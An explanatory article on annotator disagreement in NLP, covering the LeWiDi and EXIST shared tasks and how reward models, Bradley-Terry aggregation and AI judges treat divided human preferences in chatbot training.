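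The exact ceiling for toxicity depends on how one estimates p. It would be 0.70 without any correction for slips and 0.81 with a second method that estimates p from patterns across annotators. Gordon and colleagues also checked their correction on 577 comments that at least one annotator had labeled three or more times. It moved the ROC AUC only about 36% of the way toward the value based on each person's most frequent answer. The method may also score classifiers too low, since someone who wavers between two labels might accept either decision. Still, all three estimates are far below a perfect score.

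This limit applies whenever a platform makes one decision for everybody, even if its model predicts the vote shares exactly. Testing whether a model correctly predicts how people are divided requires comparing its output with the votes themselves, as Baan and colleagues recommend. In 2021, Basile and colleagues called for evaluation to account for disagreement, and LeWiDi put the idea into practice.

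### The contests of 2021 and 2023

The first shared task used five datasets. Teams had to predict parts of speech in tweets, whether a phrase referred to something already mentioned, which of two short texts was funnier, and, for two of the datasets, what images showed. Only the humor task depended mainly on taste. *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 100 groups signed up but only one submitted an official entry. Two others said they couldn't come up with a new method.

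The contest had only one entrant, so it showed little, but the organizers' own comparisons are more useful. In the four tasks where they compared the same model trained on majority labels and on soft labels, training on soft labels gave better F1 and cross-entropy. On the photographs, for instance, F1 rose from 0.646 to 0.698.

The 2023 contest was more relevant to value disagreement. Its four datasets covered hate speech about immigration and Brexit, sexism in Arabic tweets, abuse of chatbots, and offensive tweets about American politics and Covid-19. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* reports that more than 130 groups registered and 30 teams submitted predictions.

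Three Muslim immigrants to the United Kingdom and three other people labeled each Brexit tweet. Whenever the two groups disagreed completely, it was the immigrants who labeled the tweet hateful. Six people can't represent two populations, but the pattern is too regular to be the result of carelessness. The shared task assigned gold labels at random when votes were tied, so chance decided which group's label counted as correct on these tweets.

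The organizers of the same contest found that 14 of the best entries disagreed with the gold labels 46% of the time on items where annotators were split between 40% and 60%. Ties also explain this figure, since the gold label on such an item depends on a coin toss or one or two votes. No system could have done very well on these items.

None of the seven best teams in 2023 published a paper, so it is hard to learn from them. The top two apparently trained on soft labels, but so did some of the worst teams.

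### Measuring the distance from the votes

In the 2023 shared task, the organizers ranked entries mainly by cross-entropy. The lowest possible cross-entropy on a dataset is the entropy of its annotators' votes, so scores are not comparable across datasets. The best entries scored 0.185 on abuse of chatbots and 0.469 on sexism in Arabic text, but much of that gap is because annotators disagreed more about sexism.

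Cross-entropy also scores errors of the same size differently. Suppose 60% of annotators accept a joke, and one model predicts 99% while another predicts 21%. Both are off by 39 points, but the first has a cross-entropy of 1.85 and the second 1.03, even though the second gets the majority label wrong. Cross-entropy penalizes near-certainty so heavily that always giving full probability to the most common label scored 8.9 on the Arabic data.

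For the third contest, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, replaced cross-entropy with two distances. The Manhattan distance adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares for all labels. One item in the irony data is a reply to "Oh dear" that reads "It's ok, wine has fixed everything". All three annotators called it ironic. If a system predicts 70% "ironic" and 30% "not ironic", its distance is:

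|1 − 0.7| + |0 − 0.3| = 0.6

With two labels, the Manhattan distance is always twice the error in the share, which here is 30 points.

For rating scales, the organizers chose the Wasserstein distance, which Ignatev and colleagues also used as a training loss. It measures how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the actual ratings. In one item from the sarcasm data, Steve says "hi!" and the other person answers "hi". Four annotators rated the answer 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6. The table compares these ratings with two invented predictions.

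| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Prediction A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Prediction B | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

Correcting prediction A means moving a quarter of the total from 1 to 2 and another quarter from 1 to 3, which gives a distance of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.75. Correcting B means moving a quarter from 6 to 3 and a quarter from 6 to 2, which gives 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75. The Manhattan distance is the same for both, although B has half the annotators rating a plain "hi" as completely sarcastic.

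A perfect prediction now scores zero on every dataset. Scores from different rating scales still aren't comparable, because a longer scale allows larger errors.

### Results in 2025

The third contest was smaller, with 53 registrations and 15 teams submitting predictions. It added a second challenge, which was to predict how each particular annotator had labeled an item. The four datasets were:

| Task | Items | Annotators in all | Labels |
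|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm in replies | 7,036 | 872 | 1 to 6 |
| Irony in replies, nine languages | 18,778 | 506 | yes or no |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 500 | 4 | −5 to 5 |
| Inference between sentences | 500 | 4 | three labels, several allowed |

Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected the inference items for their test of annotation errors, but the contest used only the original labels, not the later judgments about which labels were mistakes.

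For individual labels, the score was the share of wrong predictions or, on rating scales, the average error divided by the length of the scale. Lower scores are better throughout. The baseline always predicts the most frequent distribution or label in the training data.

| Task | Distribution, best / baseline | Individuals, best / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
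| Irony | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Same meaning | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

On irony, a distance of 0.422 means that the best system's predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder still. The best system got 28.9% of them wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline of always giving the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. Across all four datasets, the baseline for individuals ranked fifth.

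Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that individual irony labels were hard to predict because there were so many annotators, but that can't be the whole explanation. The sarcasm data had more annotators and fewer labels from each, about 37 compared with about 186 in the irony data. Yet the best system cut the baseline's error by 35% on sarcasm and only 9% on irony. Sarcasm was rated on a scale, which may reveal more about a person's habits than the yes-or-no labels used for irony. The nine languages in the irony data probably made prediction harder as well.

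The top three teams in the overall ranking predicted individual labels first and then combined them into a distribution. The organizers take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behavior generally improves predictions. Other methods also did well on individual tasks. On irony, the team PromotionGo trained directly on the Manhattan distance without modeling individual annotators and scored 0.428, which was not significantly different from the winner's 0.422. On inference, another team tied for first by having a language model write 128 explanations per item and measuring how much they conflicted.

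Predicting individuals may also have an advantage specific to such contests. The target for each item is the vote of the few people who happened to label it, and the teams could see who they were. In the earlier example of three strict and seven lenient annotators, a panel of five that includes all the strict ones will call an ethnic joke hateful by three votes to two, while a panel with none of them will accept it unanimously. A model given only the text can do no better than predict about 30% "hateful" for both panels. A model also given the voters' identities can predict both results exactly, but this is of little help to a developer who wants to know what people outside the panel think.

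### Past labels and demographics

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt and asked for that person's label on a new item. The team had first trained the model on more than 40 other high-disagreement datasets, and then on each contest dataset. When the team tested the parts separately, the annotator's past labels brought large gains on every dataset, while demographic information made almost no difference. Training on the contest data was also crucial, but the extra datasets helped only on irony.

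Ignatev and colleagues, whose team came second, used only ten past labels per annotator and did no further training. Their models reproduced some of the annotators' personal habits. One of the four annotators who compared questions often gave a 0 to unrelated pairs that the others rated negatively. The models predicted this for that annotator, but never predicted a 0 for two others who rarely used it.

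The models were worse at predicting disagreement on items that looked simple. Ignatev and colleagues give the example of an exchange in which someone recalls the days when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half of the annotators found this ironic, but the models often predicted that everyone would agree on such items. GPT-4o beat the baseline on the distribution of irony labels, while Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 fell below it, which the team attributes to weaker support for some of the nine languages. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better.

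Demographics were more useful to some teams that trained smaller models. A team from McMaster University improved its model by adding annotators' demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity. Another team, twinhter, gained most from demographics on the datasets with few annotators. With only four annotators, though, a nationality or an age may simply identify the individual, as rare combinations of traits did in Orlikowski and colleagues' work. A third team found that a summary of an annotator's past labels often worked better than demographics, although the best choice varied with the measure.

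### What the contests have not tested

Every annotator in the 2025 test data also appeared in the training data, so the contest doesn't show how well any system would predict the judgments of a new annotator, let alone those of a member of the public who has never labeled anything.

The best scores also come from very small test sets. Each of the two tasks with four annotators had only 50 test items. The winning system on those tasks, twinhter, had hundreds of labels from each annotator and also used the explanations they had written. Most projects have neither that many labels per annotator nor written explanations.

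The 2025 tasks are mostly about meaning. Whether two questions mean the same thing, or one sentence follows from another, depends on how people read them. Irony and sarcasm depend on what the writer intended, and in the sarcasm data the writers rated their own replies. People's backgrounds surely affect how they read tone, but annotators in the four tasks were not asked to judge whether something was acceptable. The 2023 contest did include such judgments, but it scored only the overall prediction for each item, so no LeWiDi contest has yet scored predictions of what particular people find hateful, sexist or offensive.

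There is no sign of a fourth edition. The contest's site, LeWiDi (2025), presents the third as the latest. The workshop that hosted the third edition has since been succeeded by NLPerspectives' *5th Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (2026), whose page mentions no shared task.

### EXIST and judgments of sexism

EXIST, a separate series of contests on sexism in social media, has continued. In the latest, EXIST 2026, teams were asked to decide whether memes and TikTok videos in English and Spanish were sexist, what their creators intended, and what kind of sexism they contained. The 122 teams submitted 783 sets of single labels and 523 sets of probabilities.

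The organizers score entries that give single labels against gold labels, and entries that give probabilities against the shares of annotators who chose each label. In the basic task on memes, a gold label requires the votes of more than three annotators, and the organizers remove any meme without one from the gold-label score. A meme whose annotators split three to three therefore counts only in the probability score, so the gold-label score doesn't measure how a system handles the most disputed memes.

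Both scores use a measure that accounts for how the labels are related, so confusing a sexist meme with a harmless one lowers the score more than confusing two kinds of sexism. This is sensible for moderation, but it means the organizers have decided which disagreements matter most.

Some disagreement about sexism may come from missing context. *Beyond Text* describes a system for the 2025 contest that searched the web for current information and added it to the posts. The system ranked first in the evaluation of probabilities, and the paper credits the added context with resolving ambiguities about current events and cultural trends.

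For 2026 the organizers supplied recordings of people's eye movements, heart rate and brain activity as they looked at the memes and videos, hoping to capture reactions that the labels leave out. Such signals might show that someone paid attention or was upset. They are less likely to show what that person counts as sexist, since two people can be equally shocked by a video and still disagree about whether it is sexist or condemns sexism.

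## What does a reward model do with divided preferences?

LeWiDi and EXIST test how well models predict people's labels. A reward model has the narrower task of giving each chatbot answer a single score, which can't record that some people liked the answer and others disliked it. When people disagree about two answers, their votes can only affect which answer scores higher and by how much.

### From votes to a gap in scores

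Reward models commonly rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that an annotator will prefer B:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = r(B) − r(A)

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting votes as noisy observations of one shared truth. The Dawid-Skene model makes much the same assumption about labels.

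Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer B and 20% prefer answer A. If the developers train on every vote, the model's best prediction is the actual share, 0.8, as with soft labels. Putting that into the Bradley-Terry formula and solving for the gap gives:

gap = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If the developers keep only the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

| Gap in favor of B | Predicted share preferring B | Loss with all votes | Loss with majority label |
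|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.513 | 0.313 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.649 | 0.049 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 1.202 | 0.002 |

In practice, developers stop training at some point or add a penalty for large scores, a form of regularization. With a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the two squared scores, for example, the gap stops growing at about 2.1. It would stop at the same place if the vote had been 51 to 49, because the majority label would be the same, so the gap depends on the penalty and not on the size of the majority.

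A real reward model also learns from many similar comparisons, and their majority labels won't all agree. If 80% of people prefer B and five randomly chosen people vote on each comparison, B wins about 94% of the time. A model trained on those majority labels would learn a reward gap of about ln(0.94/0.06), or 2.8, which is twice the gap it would learn from the individual votes.

Both kinds of training rank B first, but the size of the gap matters later, when developers use the scores to train the chatbot. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that training on vote shares absorbs disagreement by shrinking the gap, without representing the disagreement itself. Like a soft label, the smaller gap could mean either that people are undecided or that they are split into two firm camps.

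### Pooled votes become a Borda count

With only two answers, the majority's choice ranks first whether developers use all the votes or just the majority label, but this may not hold with more answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry training on pooled votes ranks answers by their Borda count, which here is the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to another candidate.

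Suppose a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group, and annotators rank three answers: the requested joke, a milder joke and a refusal. Sixty percent of annotators rank them in that order. The other 40% put the milder joke first, the refusal second and the requested joke last.

| Answer | Preferred to requested joke | Preferred to milder joke | Preferred to refusal | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
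| Requested joke | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Milder joke | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

A majority prefers the requested joke to each of the other answers, but the milder joke has the highest Borda count. Solving for the scores gives the milder joke a score 0.31 higher than the requested one. The reward model would therefore predict that 58% of annotators prefer the milder joke to the requested one, but only 40% do.

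This happens because the model gives each answer a single score and can't match every percentage in the table. When the loss is minimized, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the answer with the highest average actual win rate gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof along these lines and trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

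If the developers reduce each comparison to its majority label before training, the requested joke wins both its contests and comes first. According to Halpern and colleagues, this amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many head-to-head contests they win. Taking a majority vote before training can therefore change which answer scores highest and by how much.

It isn't obvious which rule is better. The Borda count favors compromises that no group strongly objects to, and its critics say that this rewards bland answers over distinctive ones. The Borda winner also depends on which other answers are in the data. Without the refusal, the requested joke would beat the milder one 60 to 40. The requested joke would also come first if the developers had included four nearly identical versions of it and annotators split evenly between them. Each version would have a Borda count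 of 0.54, compared with 0.52 for the milder joke. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for chatbots, because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every answer any score. A real reward model calculates all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score affects others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one answer below another even when every annotator preferred the first. The theorem is a good guide to the intended result of pooled training, but a real reward model may not achieve it.

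### Votes don't show how much people care

A vote counts the same whether an annotator slightly prefers an answer or badly needs it. Return to the comparison in which 80% prefer B and 20% prefer A. Suppose each person in the 80% gains 0.1 from getting B instead of A, while each person in the 20% gains 1.0 from getting A instead of B. The average benefit of choosing A is:

0.2 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12

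A reward model can rank one response well above another that would benefit users more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the developers train on everyone's votes, the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but low-income students may not find out how they could afford college.

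Better training can't fix this, because the votes don't record how much each person gains. If the 20% had gained only 0.3 from A, B would have had the higher average benefit (0.08 against 0.06), but the votes would have been the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Halpern and colleagues explain that votes don't fully capture how strongly people prefer an option. People who care more may vote more consistently, but beyond a certain point, caring more hardly changes how someone votes. Suppose everyone votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula. If everyone has a personal gap of 1.39 in favor of B, B gets 80% of the votes. If instead 90% of people have a gap of 2.08 in favor of B and 10% have a gap of 30 in favor of A, B still gets 80% of the votes, but the average gap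 favors A by 1.1.

Pooling preferences works when people differ only through ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the reward model ranks answers by average benefit if the variation around that average has the same reasonably regular pattern for every answer. The ranking can go wrong when some answers divide people more than others. In a simulation, the researchers gave each alternative a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, the benefit equaled the number. From 0.8 upward, it was twice the number half the time and zero otherwise, so the average benefit still equaled the number. An alternative at 0.9 was better on average than one at 0.7, but it would win only about 50% of its comparisons, while the one at 0.7 would win about 80%. The learned scores closely followed these win rates, known as the Borda count, rather than the average benefit.

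Developers could collect ratings instead of comparisons, since a model trained to minimize squared error learns the average rating. This would help if ratings measured benefit, but on a scale from 1 to 5, a student who urgently needs information about grants can't rate it higher than 5, and someone who merely likes it may also give it a 5. Developers could also collect more than one comparison from each annotator. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two per person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences under certain conditions.

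Average benefit isn't clearly the right goal either. It requires comparing one person's gains with another's, and it gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous. Their result is a reason not to read reward scores as measures of average benefit, but it doesn't show that developers should always maximize average benefit.

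### An incentive to misreport

Annotators can also gain from voting dishonestly under the Borda count. In the example with three answers, 60% of annotators want the requested joke but don't get it, partly because they honestly say they prefer the milder joke to a refusal. Suppose about a third of them, 21% of all annotators, claim to prefer the refusal. The milder joke's win rate against the refusal then falls from 100% to 79%, and its Borda count falls from 0.70 to 0.595. The requested joke, which stays at 0.60, now comes first.

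Siththaranjan and colleagues take this possibility from voting theory and present no evidence that annotators do it. A crowdworker who sees a few random comparisons rarely knows how others will vote or which answers are competing. An organized group of users who rate a chatbot's answers in large numbers might have a better chance. Developers would find such votes hard to spot, because they look the same as votes from people who really prefer refusals.

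### Why annotators disagree about chatbot answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on real disagreements, using the individual votes behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and said whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between the two answers' ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

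A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the votes were ties or slight preferences. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. Each answer was significantly preferred by at least one annotator in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of causes of disagreement from 100 divided pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, often assigning more than one cause to a pair.

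| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |
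| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Most of the disagreements were about style or came from unclear requests. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. Disagreements about safety were less common. In one case, a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer said there were none, and the other listed some.

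The share of safety disputes depends heavily on what users ask. MultiPref includes prompts from a collection about harmful requests, which probably explains why safety and kinds of refusal appeared there and not in HelpSteer2. The percentages are imprecise because only 50 pairs were sampled per dataset. Even if 5% of HelpSteer2's divided pairs were about safety, a sample of 50 would contain none about 8% of the time.

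The paper concludes that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not annotator error, and attributes more than 75% of them to factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers, without asking the annotators. If an annotator had chosen at random between two answers of different lengths, the disagreement could still look like one about length. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the chatbot's answers, not careless annotation. Some annotators may have missed those mistakes, while others may have noticed them but thought they mattered less. An unclear request can also divide people who have the same values but interpret it differently.

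A case in *JudgeProfile* (2026) provides more direct evidence that people can agree on the qualities of two answers and still disagree about how much those qualities matter. All seven participants said that answer A was more cautious and answer B was more direct, yet two preferred A overall and five preferred B.

### Votes that never reach the reward model

Developers often discard such disagreements before training. HelpSteer2 originally excluded samples with high disagreement, and its creators published only combined scores. Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded samples and, with the creators' help, released the individual annotations for both datasets. Many other datasets contain no record of disagreement to restore. Xu, Santosh and Plank note in a position paper on human label variation that major public preference datasets have either one annotator per comparison or a single consensus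 label.

A method can also keep minority votes but give them less weight. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this in a method meant to capture cultural differences. It compares each minority annotator's choice with the scores of a general reward model. The further the general model scores the rejected answer above the chosen one, the less the annotator's choice counts in training. According to the paper, such a choice could be a genuine cultural preference or a mistake, and a mistake becomes more likely as the disagreement grows.

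This is sensible if most large disagreements are slips. But a group's most distinctive preferences will also be far from the general model's scores, so the method reduces the influence of the votes that best show how the group differs. Like scoring annotators against the majority, it measures how far a vote is from the usual opinion but doesn't identify the reason.

### Scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied how reward models handle disagreement by training several on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter language model. Some used the Bradley-Terry formula, while others, trained only on HelpSteer2, predicted each answer's rating. The researchers trained each type once on combined labels and once on all the individual labels, then tested it on 500 new pairs.

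The rating model trained on combined labels gave these average gaps between the two answers:

| HelpSteer2 pairs | Average gap in predicted rating |
|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| All divided pairs | 1.22 |
| Pairs with significant preferences both ways | 1.34 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.86 |

The gap on the most sharply divided pairs was about 85% as large as on pairs where annotators agreed. The model gave smaller gaps to ties, so it could to some extent detect when two answers were about equally good, but it didn't similarly reduce the gap when annotators disagreed.

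Training on every vote made the models less confident in general. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry model's average probability for the answer it favored fell from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. But Zhang and colleagues found that even these models treated divided pairs much like agreed ones.

This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which training on all the votes produced a smaller gap for a divided pair, because that pair's votes were in the training data. For a new pair, the model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree. A reward model that can't do this will learn roughly the same moderate confidence for every pair. Keeping the minority's votes is therefore necessary for a model to learn about disagreement, but it isn't enough.

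The researchers also tested whether small gaps could be used to find sharply divided pairs. They measured this with the AUROC, the same statistic as the ROC AUC used for toxicity above, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen pair from the rest of the test. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry and rating models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, whichever labels they were trained on. Two much larger published reward models, Skywork and Nemotron, scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref.

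On HelpSteer2, the average gap was smaller on divided pairs than on agreed ones, so scores below 0.5 don't necessarily mean that the models were more decisive on divided pairs. The other pairs in the test probably included ties, which have even smaller gaps and would pull the AUROC down. Either way, a developer can't use the gap from an ordinary reward model to find where people disagree.

### Predicting a range of scores

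Some reward models predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions. One predicts a mean and a variance, which describe a bell curve of how much different people would value the answer. The other assigns a probability to each of several possible scores, so it can represent two separate camps. In both, the spread represents differences missing from the model's input, such as who is judging, and it should remain however much training data is added.

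With the bell curves, the probability that an annotator prefers B is:

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((μ(B) − μ(A)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here μ is an answer's mean score, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard bell curve. The probability is 80% if the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.84, and also if the means differ by 10 and both standard deviations are 8.4. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out that different combinations of means and variances can produce the same preference probabilities, which makes the learned variance hard to interpret.

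Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by using the strength of each preference. In their model, an annotator calls two answers a tie if their scores differ by less than 0.5, slightly prefers one if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and significantly prefers one if they differ by more. If the difference between A and B averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, most people are close to indifferent, but with a standard deviation of 2.5, most people have a preference and many have a strong one.

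| Standard deviation of the difference | Significantly prefer A | Slightly prefer A | Tie | Slightly prefer B | Significantly prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 27% | 15% | 16% | 15% | 27% |

An ordinary reward model would give A and B equal scores in both cases. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to match the share of annotators who gave each of the five responses, so it could learn to distinguish the two cases. They identified divided pairs by looking for standard deviations that were large relative to the gap between the means.

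They also trained a model on HelpSteer2 that predicts how many annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5. It flags an answer as divisive when it predicts that 1s and 5s are both fairly likely. The table compares these models with Bradley-Terry models. Accuracy is the share of annotators' individual preferences that the model predicted correctly, so even an excellent model scores well below 100% when annotators disagree.

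| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, preference strengths | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
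| Distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new mean-and-variance model was about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry models and better at finding divided pairs. The earlier training method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, used only which answer won. It was much less accurate on these datasets, so the strength of people's preferences was evidently useful.

The improvement in detection is still modest. Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 in AUROC, but over models that scored below chance. The gain over guessing is between 0.08 and 0.15. Suppose a model achieves the best result, 0.648, and 150 of 1,000 pairs are sharply divided, as in HelpSteer2. If its scores roughly follow bell curves and the developer accepts false alarms on 20% of the other 850 pairs, the model will flag about 57 divided pairs and miss 93. It will also flag 170 other pairs, so about three out of four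 of its warnings will be wrong.

That could still be useful for choosing which pairs to send to more annotators, since 25% of the flagged pairs are divided, compared with 15% of a random selection. It isn't accurate enough to replace asking several people. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could remove the flagged pairs from training or handle them specially. Removing them would recreate HelpSteer2's original filter less accurately.

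A bell curve also describes two opposing camps poorly because it puts most people in the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues had released and found that opinions often formed clusters or opposite poles instead of varying slightly around an average. The paper's reward model can predict several peaks, and it did so more often for examples with stronger disagreement. This fits value disagreement better, but the model still doesn't show who belongs to which camp or which camp a chatbot should follow.

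### AI judges on divided pairs

Developers also use language models to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, often because human annotators are slow and expensive. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge a standard prompt from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by comparing their answers, and measured how often the judge named a winner instead of a tie.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
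|---|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| All divided pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Sharply divided pairs | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Like the reward models, the judge was about as decisive on sharply divided pairs as on agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call divided pairs ties. That is debatable when the split is 80 to 20, because picking the more popular answer would match most people's opinion. The larger problem is that benchmarks usually count the winning answer as better, so a chatbot can lose points for an answer that many people preferred.

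On divided MultiPref pairs in which one answer complied with a request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it usually preferred the one that recommended professional help or offered a solution, and it usually rejected plain statements that the chatbot could not comply. Zhang and colleagues call this bias, but they don't report how annotators voted on these pairs. A divided pair could have three votes for complying and one against, so the judge's choices may partly reflect the majority's.

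They then used their rating-distribution model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for prompts likely to divide people. Among the 50 it ranked most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's AI judge preferred the complying answer every time. In another six, one chatbot asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the judge preferred the other chatbot's answer in five. A company's chatbot would score worse for following a policy of asking for clarification, or of refusing whenever some users would consider a request unsafe.

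Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. Removing them would stop the benchmark from penalizing those policies, but leave developers without a test of how their chatbots handle contested requests. Developers could instead keep the prompts in a separate test and report how people's preferences were divided.

More recent work suggests that AI judges can sometimes recognize disagreement. In the *JudgeProfile* case, 21 language models judged the same two answers as the seven people and split 8 to 13. Each model chose a winner, so a developer using a single judge would not have seen the split. This is only one case, though, and models can disagree for different reasons than people do.

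*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tested many more judgments. It asked language models about the legal philosophy behind court opinions and dissents and allowed them to answer "unknown" or "hard to say". The less three human annotators agreed on a question, the less certain the models were. The judge in Zhang and colleagues' study could also decline to choose by calling a tie, so having that option isn't enough to explain the difference. But a tie means two answers are equally good, while "hard to say" expresses doubt about which is better. Developers might learn more about disagreement from AI judges that can also answer "hard to say".

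## Can minority preferences affect how a chatbot behaves?

Suppose again that 80% of annotators prefer answer B and 20% prefer answer A. A reward model that learns from every vote scores B higher than A by ln 4, or about 1.39. Users see only the chatbot's answers, and whether any of them ever gets answer A depends on how developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores.

### From a gap in scores to a choice of answers

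Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score so that the chatbot doesn't drift too far from the model they started with. They measure the drift with the KL divergence:

goal = average score − penalty strength × KL divergence from the starting model

Halpern and colleagues give the solution. The trained chatbot's probability for an answer is proportional to the starting probability times e^(score / penalty strength). With two answers, this means:

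odds of B over A = starting odds × e^(gap / penalty strength)

If the starting model gives both answers equally often and the gap is ln 4, the odds are 4 to the power of 1 divided by the penalty strength.

| Penalty strength | Odds of B over A | How often users get A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 to 1 | about once in a million |
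| No penalty | only B | never |

The reward model is the same in every row and was trained on all the votes, so keeping the minority's votes is not enough for them to noticeably affect the chatbot. Even a 51 to 49 split, with a reward gap of only 0.04, becomes about 98 to 2 at a penalty strength of 0.01.

Training on majority labels makes things worse mainly when the penalty is strong. In the earlier example, using panels of five raised the gap to about 2.8. At a penalty strength of 1, users would then get A about 6% of the time instead of 20%. At 0.1, they would almost never get A under either method.

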